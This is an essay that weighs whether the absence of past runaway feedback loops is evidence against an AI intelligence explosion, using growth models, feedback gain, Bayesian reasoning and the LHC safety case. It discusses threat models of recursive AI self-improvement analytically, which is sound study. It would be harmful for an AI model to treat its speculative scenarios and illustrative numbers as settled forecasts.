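# Is a Stable Past Evidence Against Runaway AI Self-Improvement?

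## The claim that a runaway loop would already have happened

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

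This is now usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) popularized, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Its meaning varies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that AI systems can build their own successors entirely. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to any case in which AI contributes to making better AI, even if humans still do nearly all the work, and whether progress then explodes, merely speeds up or fizzles out. Ord's broad sense suits the dispute better, because few people deny that AI now helps to make AI, and the disagreement is over what happens next.

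Good's argument describes a positive feedback loop, in which a change produces more change in the same direction. Sceptics reply that such loops are old and common, and that none has grown out of control. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman gives several examples. Teachers train the next generation of teachers, but the quality of teaching has not run away. Better chips run the software that engineers use to design chips. Evolution improves its own mechanisms, including mutation rates and mate choice. Newman also argues more generally that since the Earth still exists in its current form, no recursive process in its history has ever spiralled completely out of control.

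In this debate, a runaway is change that keeps feeding itself with no further outside push. The argument from past stability is that no runaway has happened so far, so the loop that would drive one is either absent or too weak. Newman accepts this argument only tentatively and grants that AI could cause the first runaway.

### Chollet's two essays

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, makes the argument at greater length in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He notes that the number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold in 50 years during the twentieth century. Computers became a million times faster after 1960, and each discovery gives later researchers better tools. Yet he writes that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps a little less. He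 concludes that scientific progress is linear, and that exponentially growing resources only offset the exponentially growing difficulty of finding anything important.

He then applies the same idea to a self-improving AI. Its first discovery takes time T and adds K to its knowledge. Later discoveries come faster, in proportion to the knowledge the AI has accumulated, but each adds less than the one before by a constant factor f, so the n-th adds about K/fⁿ. The AI's total knowledge therefore stays below a fixed ceiling. Its speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, so its rate of progress falls exponentially towards zero. If its computing resources also grow by about a factor of f at each step, it makes linear progress.

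The argument depends on the constant factor, which Chollet takes from a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the most valuable set of discoveries achievable with 100 points of effort. On average the first researcher makes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. The first drop is 61% and the second about 21%, so the decline does not follow a constant factor, which would have put the third researcher near 120. If the value of the n-th discovery instead shrank in proportion to 1/√n, the same AI would progress at a steady pace with no extra resources, and under any gentler decline it would accelerate. Chollet allows that progress could look exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remained. He also says that he had no data,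 though he later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen in support.

In his second essay, from November 2017, Chollet relied less on a model and more on the historical record. He wrote that most systems are already recursively self-improving. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater means to expand, and money can be invested to make more money. Civilisation as a whole improves its own problem-solving through books, computers and science, and he argued that this loop has "been in action for a long time" with only linear results. His explanation is that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks and opposing processes arise. Better brains would improve only one part among many, so he expected them to make no qualitative difference.

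Chollet seems to have kept to this view. In an interview transcribed in AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he repeated that science is not exploding and that counts of published papers track the resources consumed. As of August 2026, his website still listed both essays without a retraction, though the 2017 essay, which he first called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", now has the softer word "Implausibility" in its title. According to Summify's summary of a more recent talk, he encourages work on systems that can improve themselves without constant human engineering. That is not much of a reversal, since he never denied that self-improvement happens, only that it explodes.

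### What Yudkowsky's reply settles

Yudkowsky answered the second essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agrees that the world is full of "recursive self-improvement" if the term means any causal process with at least one positive loop. But he argues that a fission bomb also fits this definition, with neutrons releasing more neutrons far faster than human neurons fire, so the harmlessness of slow loops doesn't guarantee that fast ones are harmless. He calls Chollet's inference an example of the "precedented, therefore harmless" fallacy, and compares it to claiming that a supernova must be manageable because society already manages thermonuclear weapons.

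Yudkowsky's factual objections to Chollet have mixed success. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step, and Yudkowsky refutes this with world GDP. But steady percentage growth is not a runaway, so the counterexample shows only that some growth is not linear, not that anything has exploded. Yudkowsky also broadly concedes that science, which Chollet considers the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, has progressed linearly in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies and expects a single unified agent to avoid their failures, but he gives no evidence for either belief. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) argues in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* that science has in fact been accelerating, because advances in one field help others. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics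 helps engineers build computers. Neither Barak nor Chollet quantifies the progress itself, so their disagreement is hard to judge.

The most useful exchange is about bottlenecks. Chollet claims that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to wait for their computers. He guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold, with the rest lost to waiting on experiments. Nobody has ever tried this or anything close to it, so the historical record contains no result to check his guess against.

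None of this shows that an AI self-improvement loop would be strong. Yudkowsky says at the outset that he is judging whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion.

### The argument in four premises

Newman and Chollet leave some steps unstated. With those filled in, the argument from past stability has four premises:

1. If the loop is real, it was already closed and strong enough in the past to run away.
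2. There was time for a runaway to show.
3. People would have seen a runaway, and they have seen none.
4. The future lies inside the tested range, meaning the strengths, speeds and inputs under which the past actually tried the loop out.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that no loop of the required kind existed. Any conclusion about the future also requires premise 4.

In premise 1, "closed" means that the loop's output supplies the very input that limits further output. Newman's own examples fit this definition poorly. He says that human intelligence limits teaching and that manufacturing limits chips, but a good teacher does not give pupils larger brains, and faster design software does not by itself build a chip factory. If those loops were never closed, we should have expected them not to explode, whatever closed loops do. A sceptic can answer that AI's loop is not closed either, because it is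 limited by hardware and data rather than by ideas. *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), an essay on the Interconnects blog, makes roughly this argument. It argues that a runaway requires a closed loop, bigger gains from each new model and no loss to friction, and that friction will probably undermine all three conditions. This is a fair position, but it rests on facts about AI development, and the history of teaching adds little support for it.

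Premise 2 depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes. A generation of teachers takes decades to train the next, so a few centuries contain only a handful of cycles and may be a short test of whether the loop runs away. A software loop could complete as many cycles in much less time.

People can disagree about what counts as a runaway, even though premise 3 sounds like the safest of the four. Yudkowsky remarks that the civilisation of 2017 would seem to have magic to someone from 1517, and any human might seem to have magic to a chimpanzee. It also matters whether anyone would survive the most destructive kind of runaway to notice it.

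Chollet is unusual in giving reasons for premise 4. The past record applies to AI if brains were never the bottleneck, because replacing them with better ones would then change little. If they were the bottleneck, AI takes the loop outside the range in which anyone has tested it. Uranium lay in the ground for billions of years without exploding, but that was poor evidence about what would happen once physicists purified and assembled it.

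### How much the argument is supposed to prove

Sceptics who appeal to a quiet past draw conclusions of quite different strength from it.

AI already helps people make better AI, so the boldest conclusion, that there is no loop, is no longer tenable. Chollet and Newman do not believe it. Ord lists cases in which AI found better optimisation methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices. In May 2026, as Salvaggio reports, Anthropic said that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged.

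A more modest conclusion is that the loop exists but is too weak, because each trip round it adds less than the next trip needs. Newman gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and invests $5 million in a process that is 3% more efficient. The new process saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay back. This feedback is real, but it will never finance an accelerating spiral. Naam (2026) makes a current version of the argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the AI loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger merely to sustain itself. He bases this estimate on recent measurements of AI progress, which, unlike the survival of the Earth, can be evidence of how strong this particular loop is.

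The weakest conclusion is that a runaway is not near. This conclusion goes out of date quickly, and it can be true even if the loop becomes explosive later, once some missing input arrives. In 2023, Newman was fairly confident that AI was not on the cusp of a runaway, partly because he saw it doing only routine coding and some work on training data. He said he would change his mind if, among other signs, AI began to optimise training algorithms or develop new network architectures.

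Even a successful argument that the loop is too weak to run away would leave safety concerns about self-improvement. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis that AI research by AI will bring rapid progress, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much harder to refute. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* likewise expresses great doubt about the most extreme scenarios but holds that self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities enough to matter for safety.

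### Two arguments that are easy to confuse with it

Plain trend extrapolation assumes that a rate of change will continue. Someone who expects 2% growth next year because growth was 2% last year has made no claim about loops, and extrapolation can just as easily predict an explosion. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. That year is nearly over, and the prediction has failed. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses this case to warn against projecting rapid growth forward, and the same caution applies to projecting stability forward.

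A related but more serious argument appeals to diminishing returns, and the philosopher Thorstad is one of its main defenders. He disputes the claim that sustained, accelerating growth will produce machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five grounds for doubt: such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, physical limits rule out some routes to improvement, and intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion bear the burden of proof and have not met it, though he does not call an explosion physically impossible.

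Thorstad uses history as a source of measurements. For example, he cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Researchers can put such a number into a growth model to calculate how much it changes the likelihood of a runaway, and they can replace it with a better measurement. The fact that no runaway has occurred doesn't by itself provide such a number. Thorstad also doesn't need premises 1 to 3, because the fall in chip research productivity would be just as large if every loop in history turned out to have been open, or too slow to show anything.

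Chollet combines the two arguments, but a reader can reject either one and accept the other. His 2012 model is about diminishing returns, while his 2017 list of robots, empires and investors gives cases where no explosion happened.

Thorstad does need something like premise 4, because he applies measurements of human research to research by machines. He defends this step by saying that easy discoveries run out because of the nature of the problems, not the agents working on them, so the remaining discoveries are hard for any researcher. This is plausible, but it leaves open how many machine researchers there will be and whether each discovery will make it possible to add more.

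## Positive feedback and the threshold for runaway

A loop can be real, closed and active the whole time without ever running away. The outcome depends on its gain, which is how much further change one trip round the loop adds per unit of change. Suppose an outside push raises some quantity by 1 unit, and the loop has a constant gain g. The first trip adds g units. Those units go round as well and add g², the next trip adds g³, and the total is

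S = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying every term by g gives gS = g + g² + g³ + …, which is the same series without its opening 1. Subtracting leaves S − gS = 1, so

S = 1/(1 − g).

This works only if g is below 1, because otherwise the terms don't shrink towards zero. A gain of 0.5 doubles the original push, 0.9 multiplies it by ten, and 0.99 multiplies it by a hundred. At a gain of exactly 1, each trip adds as much as the original push, so the total grows linearly without limit. Above 1, each trip adds more than the one before.

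Climate scientists have often had to explain this, because their field has its own argument from past stability. In Skeptical Science's *Does positive feedback necessarily mean runaway warming?*, a sceptic asks why the Earth has not already overheated, if warming releases carbon dioxide and carbon dioxide causes more warming. The article answers that each round of extra warming is smaller than the last, and after a few rounds the additions are negligible. Gavin (2006), in *Runaway tipping points of no return*, makes the same point with the series above, and adds that the Earth, unlike Venus, behaves as if its gain were below 1.

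The sceptic is right that a gain well above 1 would have been noticeable after enough rounds, but a past without a runaway is as compatible with a gain of 0.9 as with no feedback at all. In AI research, a gain of 0.9 would turn every unit of improvement that people made into ten without causing a runaway. A runaway also doesn't have to go on for ever. When an amplifier's output feeds back into its input with a gain above 1, the sound grows into a shriek, as Skeptical Science notes, and stops growing when the equipment can get no louder.

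Near the threshold, a short record is very weak evidence of whether a loop will run away. The first ten terms of the series add up to about 9.6 for a gain of 0.99 and about 10.5 for a gain of 1.01, so a 10% measurement error could hide the difference. After 100 terms the totals are about 63 and 170. After 1,000 terms the total for the weaker loop is almost at its limit of 100, and the total for the stronger one has passed two million.

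The ceiling also requires the gain to stay a fixed distance below 1. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, every term is smaller than the one before, yet the total eventually passes any number. This is possible because the ratio of each term to the one before, which corresponds to the gain, approaches 1. Chollet's ceiling on an AI's knowledge depends on the same condition.

### Growth that continues and growth that speeds up

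A climate has a resting state, so a climate scientist asks whether a push will carry it away for good. A technology is usually improving already, and the question is whether it will improve faster. Economists often model this with the equation

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The growth exponent p expresses how strongly the level of A affects its own growth. Toby Ord describes the possible regimes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If p is 0, A gains the same amount every year. If p lies between 0 and 1, A gains more each year, but its percentage growth falls. At p = 1 the percentage stays constant, which is exponential growth. Above 1 the percentage itself keeps rising, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this.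 The date marks a point before which some other process must take over.

The table shows four such curves, all starting at A = 1 and growing at first by 1% a year (k = 0.01).

| Growth exponent p | Year 25 | Year 50 | Year 90 | Year 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 1.27 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| 1 (exponential) | 1.28 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 |
| 2 (hyperbolic) | 1.33 | 2.00 | 10 | 100 |

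A constant gain above 1 produces exponential growth (p = 1), not the hyperbola, if each trip round the loop takes the same time. With a gain of 1.01 and trips that take a month, for example, the additions grow by 1% every month. For p to exceed 1, the gain must also rise as A rises, or the trips must get shorter. The threshold for "runaway" is therefore lower in climate science, where the word means a gain above 1, than in growth models, where it means p above 1.

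People who argue about AI often switch from one meaning to the other. Chollet's investor can have a gain above 1 for decades at a constant rate of return. The fortune keeps growing but never explodes, as p = 1 implies, so the example is no evidence about loops with a higher p. Good's argument has the same gap. If a machine can design a better machine, improvement can continue, but it doesn't follow that the pace will increase, because the next design may be much harder.

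*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to Good and tries to separate ideas that the debate conflates. AI could do research as well and as cheaply as people without causing any acceleration. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" only for cases where the growth rate rises with the level of technology while every outside input, such as human labour, stays fixed, which is the condition p > 1. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

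"A gain of 1" can refer to either threshold, depending on the scale. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the gain of AI research as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal percentage improvements. On that scale, a gain above 1 means that higher capability brings faster percentage growth, so his threshold is the growth theorists' p = 1, not the climate scientists' lower one.

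### The slow start of a hyperbola

The case p = 2 is easy to solve. When dA/dt = 0.01A², the inverse 1/A falls by 0.01 every year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero in year 100, and

A = 100/(100 − t).

At year 50, halfway to the time when A becomes infinite, A has only doubled and is growing by 2% a year. Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so the next takes 25 years and the one after that 12.5. A rises from 1 to 10 in the first 90 years and from 10 to 100 in the next nine.

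Premise 2 of the argument from past stability was that a runaway would have had time to show. Someone who watched this curve for its first 50 years would have seen one doubling and no growth rate above 2%. An ordinary exponential that also doubles in 50 years stays within 6% of it over those years. So a runaway can look stable for most of its course. The growth rate alone doesn't indicate danger either, since an exponential can grow at 2% forever.

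A longer record helps because it can show whether the growth rate has been rising. World population is the best-known example. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958. It argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome more environmental hazards and grow faster. The paper's best fit has a growth exponent of about 2.01 and gave the failed forecast for 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years. The estimates scatter around the curve by about 7%, more than the 6% separating the hyperbola from the exponential in the example above.

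By their formula, the population was growing by only about 0.08% a year around 800, yet they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This assumes that Charlemagne would have chosen a hyperbola, which he had no particular reason to do. Still, acceleration can be detected even when growth is very slow, if the record is long enough. Growth on such a curve then speeds up sharply near the end. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and that the formula implied a doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

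### How long one trip takes

Gain measures how much the additions change with each trip around the loop, so their growth per year also depends on how long a trip takes. With a gain of 1.01, the additions double after about 70 trips. That is more than 1,700 years if a trip takes 25 years, as it might for Newman's teachers, and about 16 months if a trip takes a week.

Nuclear engineers depend on this difference. Most of the neutrons from a fission appear almost instantly, but a few appear milliseconds to minutes later. A reactor needs those late neutrons to reach a gain of 1, so its power changes slowly enough for operators to control. A bomb exceeds a gain of 1 with the instant neutrons alone.

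Ord calls the time for one trip the generation time, and most of his new results concern it, but he starts with a result about continuous growth. In dA/dt = kA^p, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this comes from using a power of A, and need not hold if dA/dt is some other function f(A). A small increase dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite sum.

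His example is dA/dt = A log A. The time needed to reach a level A then grows like log(log A), which rises very slowly but without limit, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time, although it eventually grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord suggests that AI research might follow such a law if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, for example because they learn a little from one another. He admits that this case would be of minor interest if research were a continuous process, since slightly stronger or weaker returns would produce a different kind of growth.

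But AI companies improve their systems in steps, by training a model, putting it to work and using the results to train the next one. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A cannot reach infinity by that date. With steps of fixed length, even the rule that gave the hyperbola with p = 2 produces something like the doubly exponential growth of A log A. Growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date then becomes the normal case.

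For A to reach infinity at a finite date, the trips around the feedback loop must shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time. Ord cites a 1985 toy model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, half a year for the one after, and so on. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. In general, according to Ord, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times add up to a finite number and the improvements do not.

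That theorem is exact, but it can be misleading as a measure of danger. Ord compares two loops. The first multiplies A by 2^A on every trip, and its n-th trip takes 1/n units of time. The second adds only 1/n to A on its n-th trip, which takes 1/n^1.01 units. Only the second goes vertical. Yet if A starts at 1 in both, the first loop reaches a 620-digit number after four trips, while the second reaches about 15 after a million. Ord also warns that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year.

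He concludes that acceleration will probably run into a minimum generation time. Some loops in AI development are very short, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself in seconds, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better. Improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. If an explosion happens, he therefore expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the generation time, settle into a much faster exponential once that time reaches its minimum, and finally level off as the technology approaches a ceiling. The period with p above 1 would be a transition between two exponentials. The speed of the later exponential would depend on the minimum generation time, which we can't infer from past human research.

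Burtsev reaches a related limit by assuming a fixed delay between an improvement and the faster research it produces. In each delay period, the loop can multiply a small lead by at most the loop's gain, however much money and computing power a company adds. With the half-year delay he assumes, doubling the lead takes at least three and a half years at a gain of 1.1 and at least half a year at a gain of 2.

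### When the gain itself changes

The gain of a real loop rarely stays the same. A loop usually has several links, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate its gain by multiplying the strengths of those links. A link's strength is the percentage change in its output caused by a 1% change in its input. Because the strengths are multiplied, one weak link can keep the whole loop's gain low. If two links have a strength of 2 and a third has a strength of 0.1, the gain is 0.4. Strengthening only the weak link to 0.3 raises the gain to 1.2, which is over the threshold.

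This is one way a loop with a long, quiet history can become explosive late. Newman gives the example of chips that run chip-design software, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also mentions. People supplied most of the research in that loop. If AI can supply it, the weak link changes, and the past record comes from a weaker loop.

In Burtsev's model, feedback strengthens as more of AI's contributions survive testing and reach the next system, and it weakens as progress gets harder near a ceiling. In one of his scenarios, the gain starts at 0.75, crosses 1 when capability has covered about 11% of the distance to the ceiling, peaks at about 1.06, and falls back below 1 at 30%. An observer would have trouble noticing these changes, because amplification begins very gently just above the threshold. Yet the scenario reaches artificial general intelligence,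 which Burtsev places halfway to the ceiling, after 13 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback.

The numbers are illustrative, and Burtsev says no direct measurements yet constrain them. His two fastest scenarios start with gains of 1.5 and 3.75, so they assume that AI research has already crossed the threshold. The distinction between speed and gain is more useful than the dates. More money or more human researchers can make progress fast while the gain stays below 1, and a loop with a gain just above 1 can be slow. The steepness of a benchmark curve is therefore not enough to tell whether a runaway has begun.

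The gain also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal gain of 0.6, and each adds a gain of 0.5 to the other through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither would run away alone, but the pair has a gain of 1.1 and would. Burtsev proves the general version for any number of laboratories, so a measurement inside one company could miss a runaway in the industry.

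A feedback loop can also weaken as AI exhausts the gains available in the work it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves only part of the work. If two necessary computations each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can speed up only one of them, even an infinite speed-up only halves the total cost. The spurt then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other computation. Ceilings on efficiency have a similar effect, since software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

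World population is a real example of a feedback loop that fell back. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds that growth closely followed the p = 2 equation from 1700 to 2000, on a curve that would reach infinity in 2030. Before 1700 it had followed a curve about four times slower. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, mainly because carbon dioxide and population rose together, which is fairly weak evidence of causation. The evidence for the growth pattern itself is stronger, though the older population figures are rough estimates. By the growth theorists' definition, world population was in a runaway for about three centuries, so premise 3, that nobody has ever seen a runaway, is true only if the word means something more dramatic.

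That runaway began to weaken long before the effect was visible in the total population. Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* dates the peak of the growth rate to 1970. Yet the historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the 1960 formula gave fairly accurate totals until about 1993. People had begun to choose smaller families. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended an average of slightly more than two children per family, but their equation had no term for that choice.

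A curve can therefore fit the data for centuries without showing that the feedback loop behind it is about to change. Ord reaches the same conclusion mathematically. Whether a process reaches a vertical asymptote depends on how f(A) behaves at every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a finite range cannot settle the question without strong assumptions about the rest. He still counts a measured growth exponent below 1 as some evidence against an explosion and one above 1 as some evidence for it. He also recommends tracking whether the exponent is rising and how far the generation time can fall.

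## How much a quiet past counts as evidence

Sceptics who make the argument from past stability usually have no measured growth exponent to point to. They have only the bare fact that nothing has run away. How much this fact should change one's mind depends on two probabilities: that of a quiet past if a loop capable of running away exists, and that of a quiet past if no such loop exists. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem turns the ratio into a rule for revising a belief:

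new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Without a loop that can run away, a quiet past is certain, so the second probability is 1 and the ratio equals the first, the probability of a quiet past given such a loop. If that probability is 1/100, even odds that the loop exists fall to 1 to 100. If the past would have been quiet either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many centuries the quiet lasted.

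If finding something would support a hypothesis, then looking for it without success must count against the hypothesis at least a little, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is literally false. But the two effects can differ greatly in size. The philosopher Elliott Sober used likelihoods to examine the slogan, and his central example is the search for fossils intermediate in form between two species. Suppose a search would find one 1% of the time if the species share an ancestor, and never if they don't. A single find would prove that they share an ancestor, while an empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and should barely change anyone's beliefs.

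Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that probabilities of this kind can't account for how geologists reason about the distant past. Geologists often treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks they are justified because the absence gives them a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. That is a good reason to treat a quiet past as the start of an inquiry, but a sceptic can't use it to decide how far to lower the probability of a runaway.

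### A worked example

Suppose that, before looking at history, someone thinks it equally likely that the AI improvement loop can run away and that it can't. Suppose also that if the loop was already closed and strong in the past, it had a 99% chance of running away visibly by now. A quiet past then had a probability of 1%, and the probability of the loop after seeing one is

(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.0099,

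or about 1%. On these assumptions the sceptic is right to be confident.

Now suppose that, if the loop exists, there was only a 20% chance that it was already closed and strong. In the other 80% of cases the past never tried it out, so a quiet past was certain. The probability of a quiet past given the loop becomes

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.802,

and the probability of the loop afterwards is 0.802/1.802, or about 45%. The same uneventful centuries take one person from 50% to 1% and another from 50% to 45%. The table gives the cases in between.

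| Chance that the loop, if it exists, was already closed and strong | Probability of a quiet past if the loop exists | Probability of the loop after a quiet past |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 1% |

The first column, the probability that the past put the loop inside the tested range, determines almost all of the result. The 1% chance of missing a runaway matters far less. It depends on whether a runaway had time to show and whether anyone would have seen it, which were premises 2 and 3 of the argument. If the record were perfect, so that a closed and strong loop could not have stayed quiet, the person who started from 20% in the first column would end at 44.4% instead of 44.5%. If the chance of missing a runaway were 10%, that person would end at 45.1%. A longer or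 better history would therefore barely change the estimate of someone who doubts that the history tested the loop at all.

The pattern holds for other starting beliefs. If the past certainly tested the loop, a starting belief of 10% falls to 0.1% and one of 90% falls to 8%. If there was a 20% chance that it did, they fall to 8% and 88%.

The person with the 20% figure initially gave a 10% probability to a loop that could already run away under past conditions. The quiet past lowers that to about 0.1%, so nearly all of the remaining 45% belongs to a loop that was open or too weak until now. Past stability is therefore strong evidence against a runaway if things go on as before, but it is little evidence against the possibility most people fear with AI, that some new input will close the loop or strengthen it.

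The figure in the first column has to come from studying the loop, for instance by asking who did the research and what limited them, because counting quiet years can't supply it. The figure should be high if Chollet is right that brains were never the bottleneck, and low otherwise.

### Laplace's rule and the changing coin

It is tempting to skip this study and simply count. Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902), the English translation of a French work from 1814, contains the classic formula for doing so. If an event has happened n times in a row, the probability that it will happen again next time is

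(n + 1)/(n + 2).

Laplace derived the rule of succession by supposing that an event has a fixed but unknown chance p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is initially equally likely. The chance of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all these values, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 successes is likewise 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of another success after n in a row, (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He put the start of recorded history 5,000 years back, or 1,826,213 days, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise tomorrow.

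For 200 years without a technological runaway, the rule of succession gives a probability of 201/202 that next year will also be quiet, so the risk is about 0.5%. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), a history of the formula, also gives a version for longer forecasts. If the first n of N trials all went one way, the probability that all N will do so is (n + 1)/(N + 1). After 200 quiet years, the chance of another 200 is 201/401, so the risk of a runaway over that period is about 50%.

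Over an unlimited future, the probability of no runaway falls to zero under Laplace's rule. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) explains that the rule can never support a universal law, such as the claim that no runaway will ever happen. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that can. The simplest way to do this is to reserve some of the initial probability for the case where p, the chance of a quiet year, is exactly 1. If half goes there and the rest is spread evenly, as in Laplace's rule, the law has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n quiet years, or 99.5% after 200. Both calculations use the same data, so the difference between 0 and 99.5% comes entirely from the initial assumptions.

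Both versions also assume that every trial is alike. Zabell states this condition precisely as exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence of outcomes must not depend on their order. For runaways, this means treating 1850 and 2026 as interchangeable, although machines wrote software in 2026 but not in 1850. Laplace gave knowledge of the mechanism more weight than the count of past outcomes. He wrote that if someone changes the coin at every throw, "the past can shed no light upon the future", and that his sunrise odds should be incomparably higher for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons.

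One could count feedback loops instead of years. Newman and Chollet between them list six, from teaching to investment, that never exploded. By Laplace's rule, the next loop has a 1 in 8 chance of exploding, which would alarm most people. Even that figure depends on a list that sceptics drew up to make their point, and the list omits nuclear fission and the three centuries in which world population grew hyperbolically.

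### Cosmic rays and the collider

The argument from past stability can still be very strong if the same kind of event has already happened naturally under harsher conditions. In 2008, the European particle physics laboratory CERN was about to start its Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which smashes protons together. Some people feared the collisions would create microscopic black holes. A black hole that absorbs matter grows and can then absorb more, so one that survived inside the Earth might eventually consume the planet.

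Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with the Earth since it formed. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimates how many of these collisions were at least as energetic as the LHC's. A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the LHC when it hits a particle at rest, and the most energetic cosmic rays observed have about a thousand times that. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the matching energy have struck the Earth. CERN expected the LHC to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two main detectors over its working life, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun has been through about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe together about 10³¹.

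This looks like a clear case where the four premises hold. The colliding particles are the same, any harm has had billions of years to appear, we would have noticed if the Sun had been destroyed, and the tested energies extend well beyond the collider's.

However, cosmic-ray collisions differ from the LHC's in one way. The LHC's beams meet head-on with opposite momentum, so a new particle can emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. A cosmic ray hits something that is standing still, and whatever the collision makes flies on at nearly the speed of light. A black hole made this way might pass straight through the planet before it could grow. Past cosmic-ray collisions had therefore matched the LHC's energy, but perhaps had never left a slow black hole inside a planet.

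Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Well-supported theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly by emitting Hawking radiation, but Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if they were stable.

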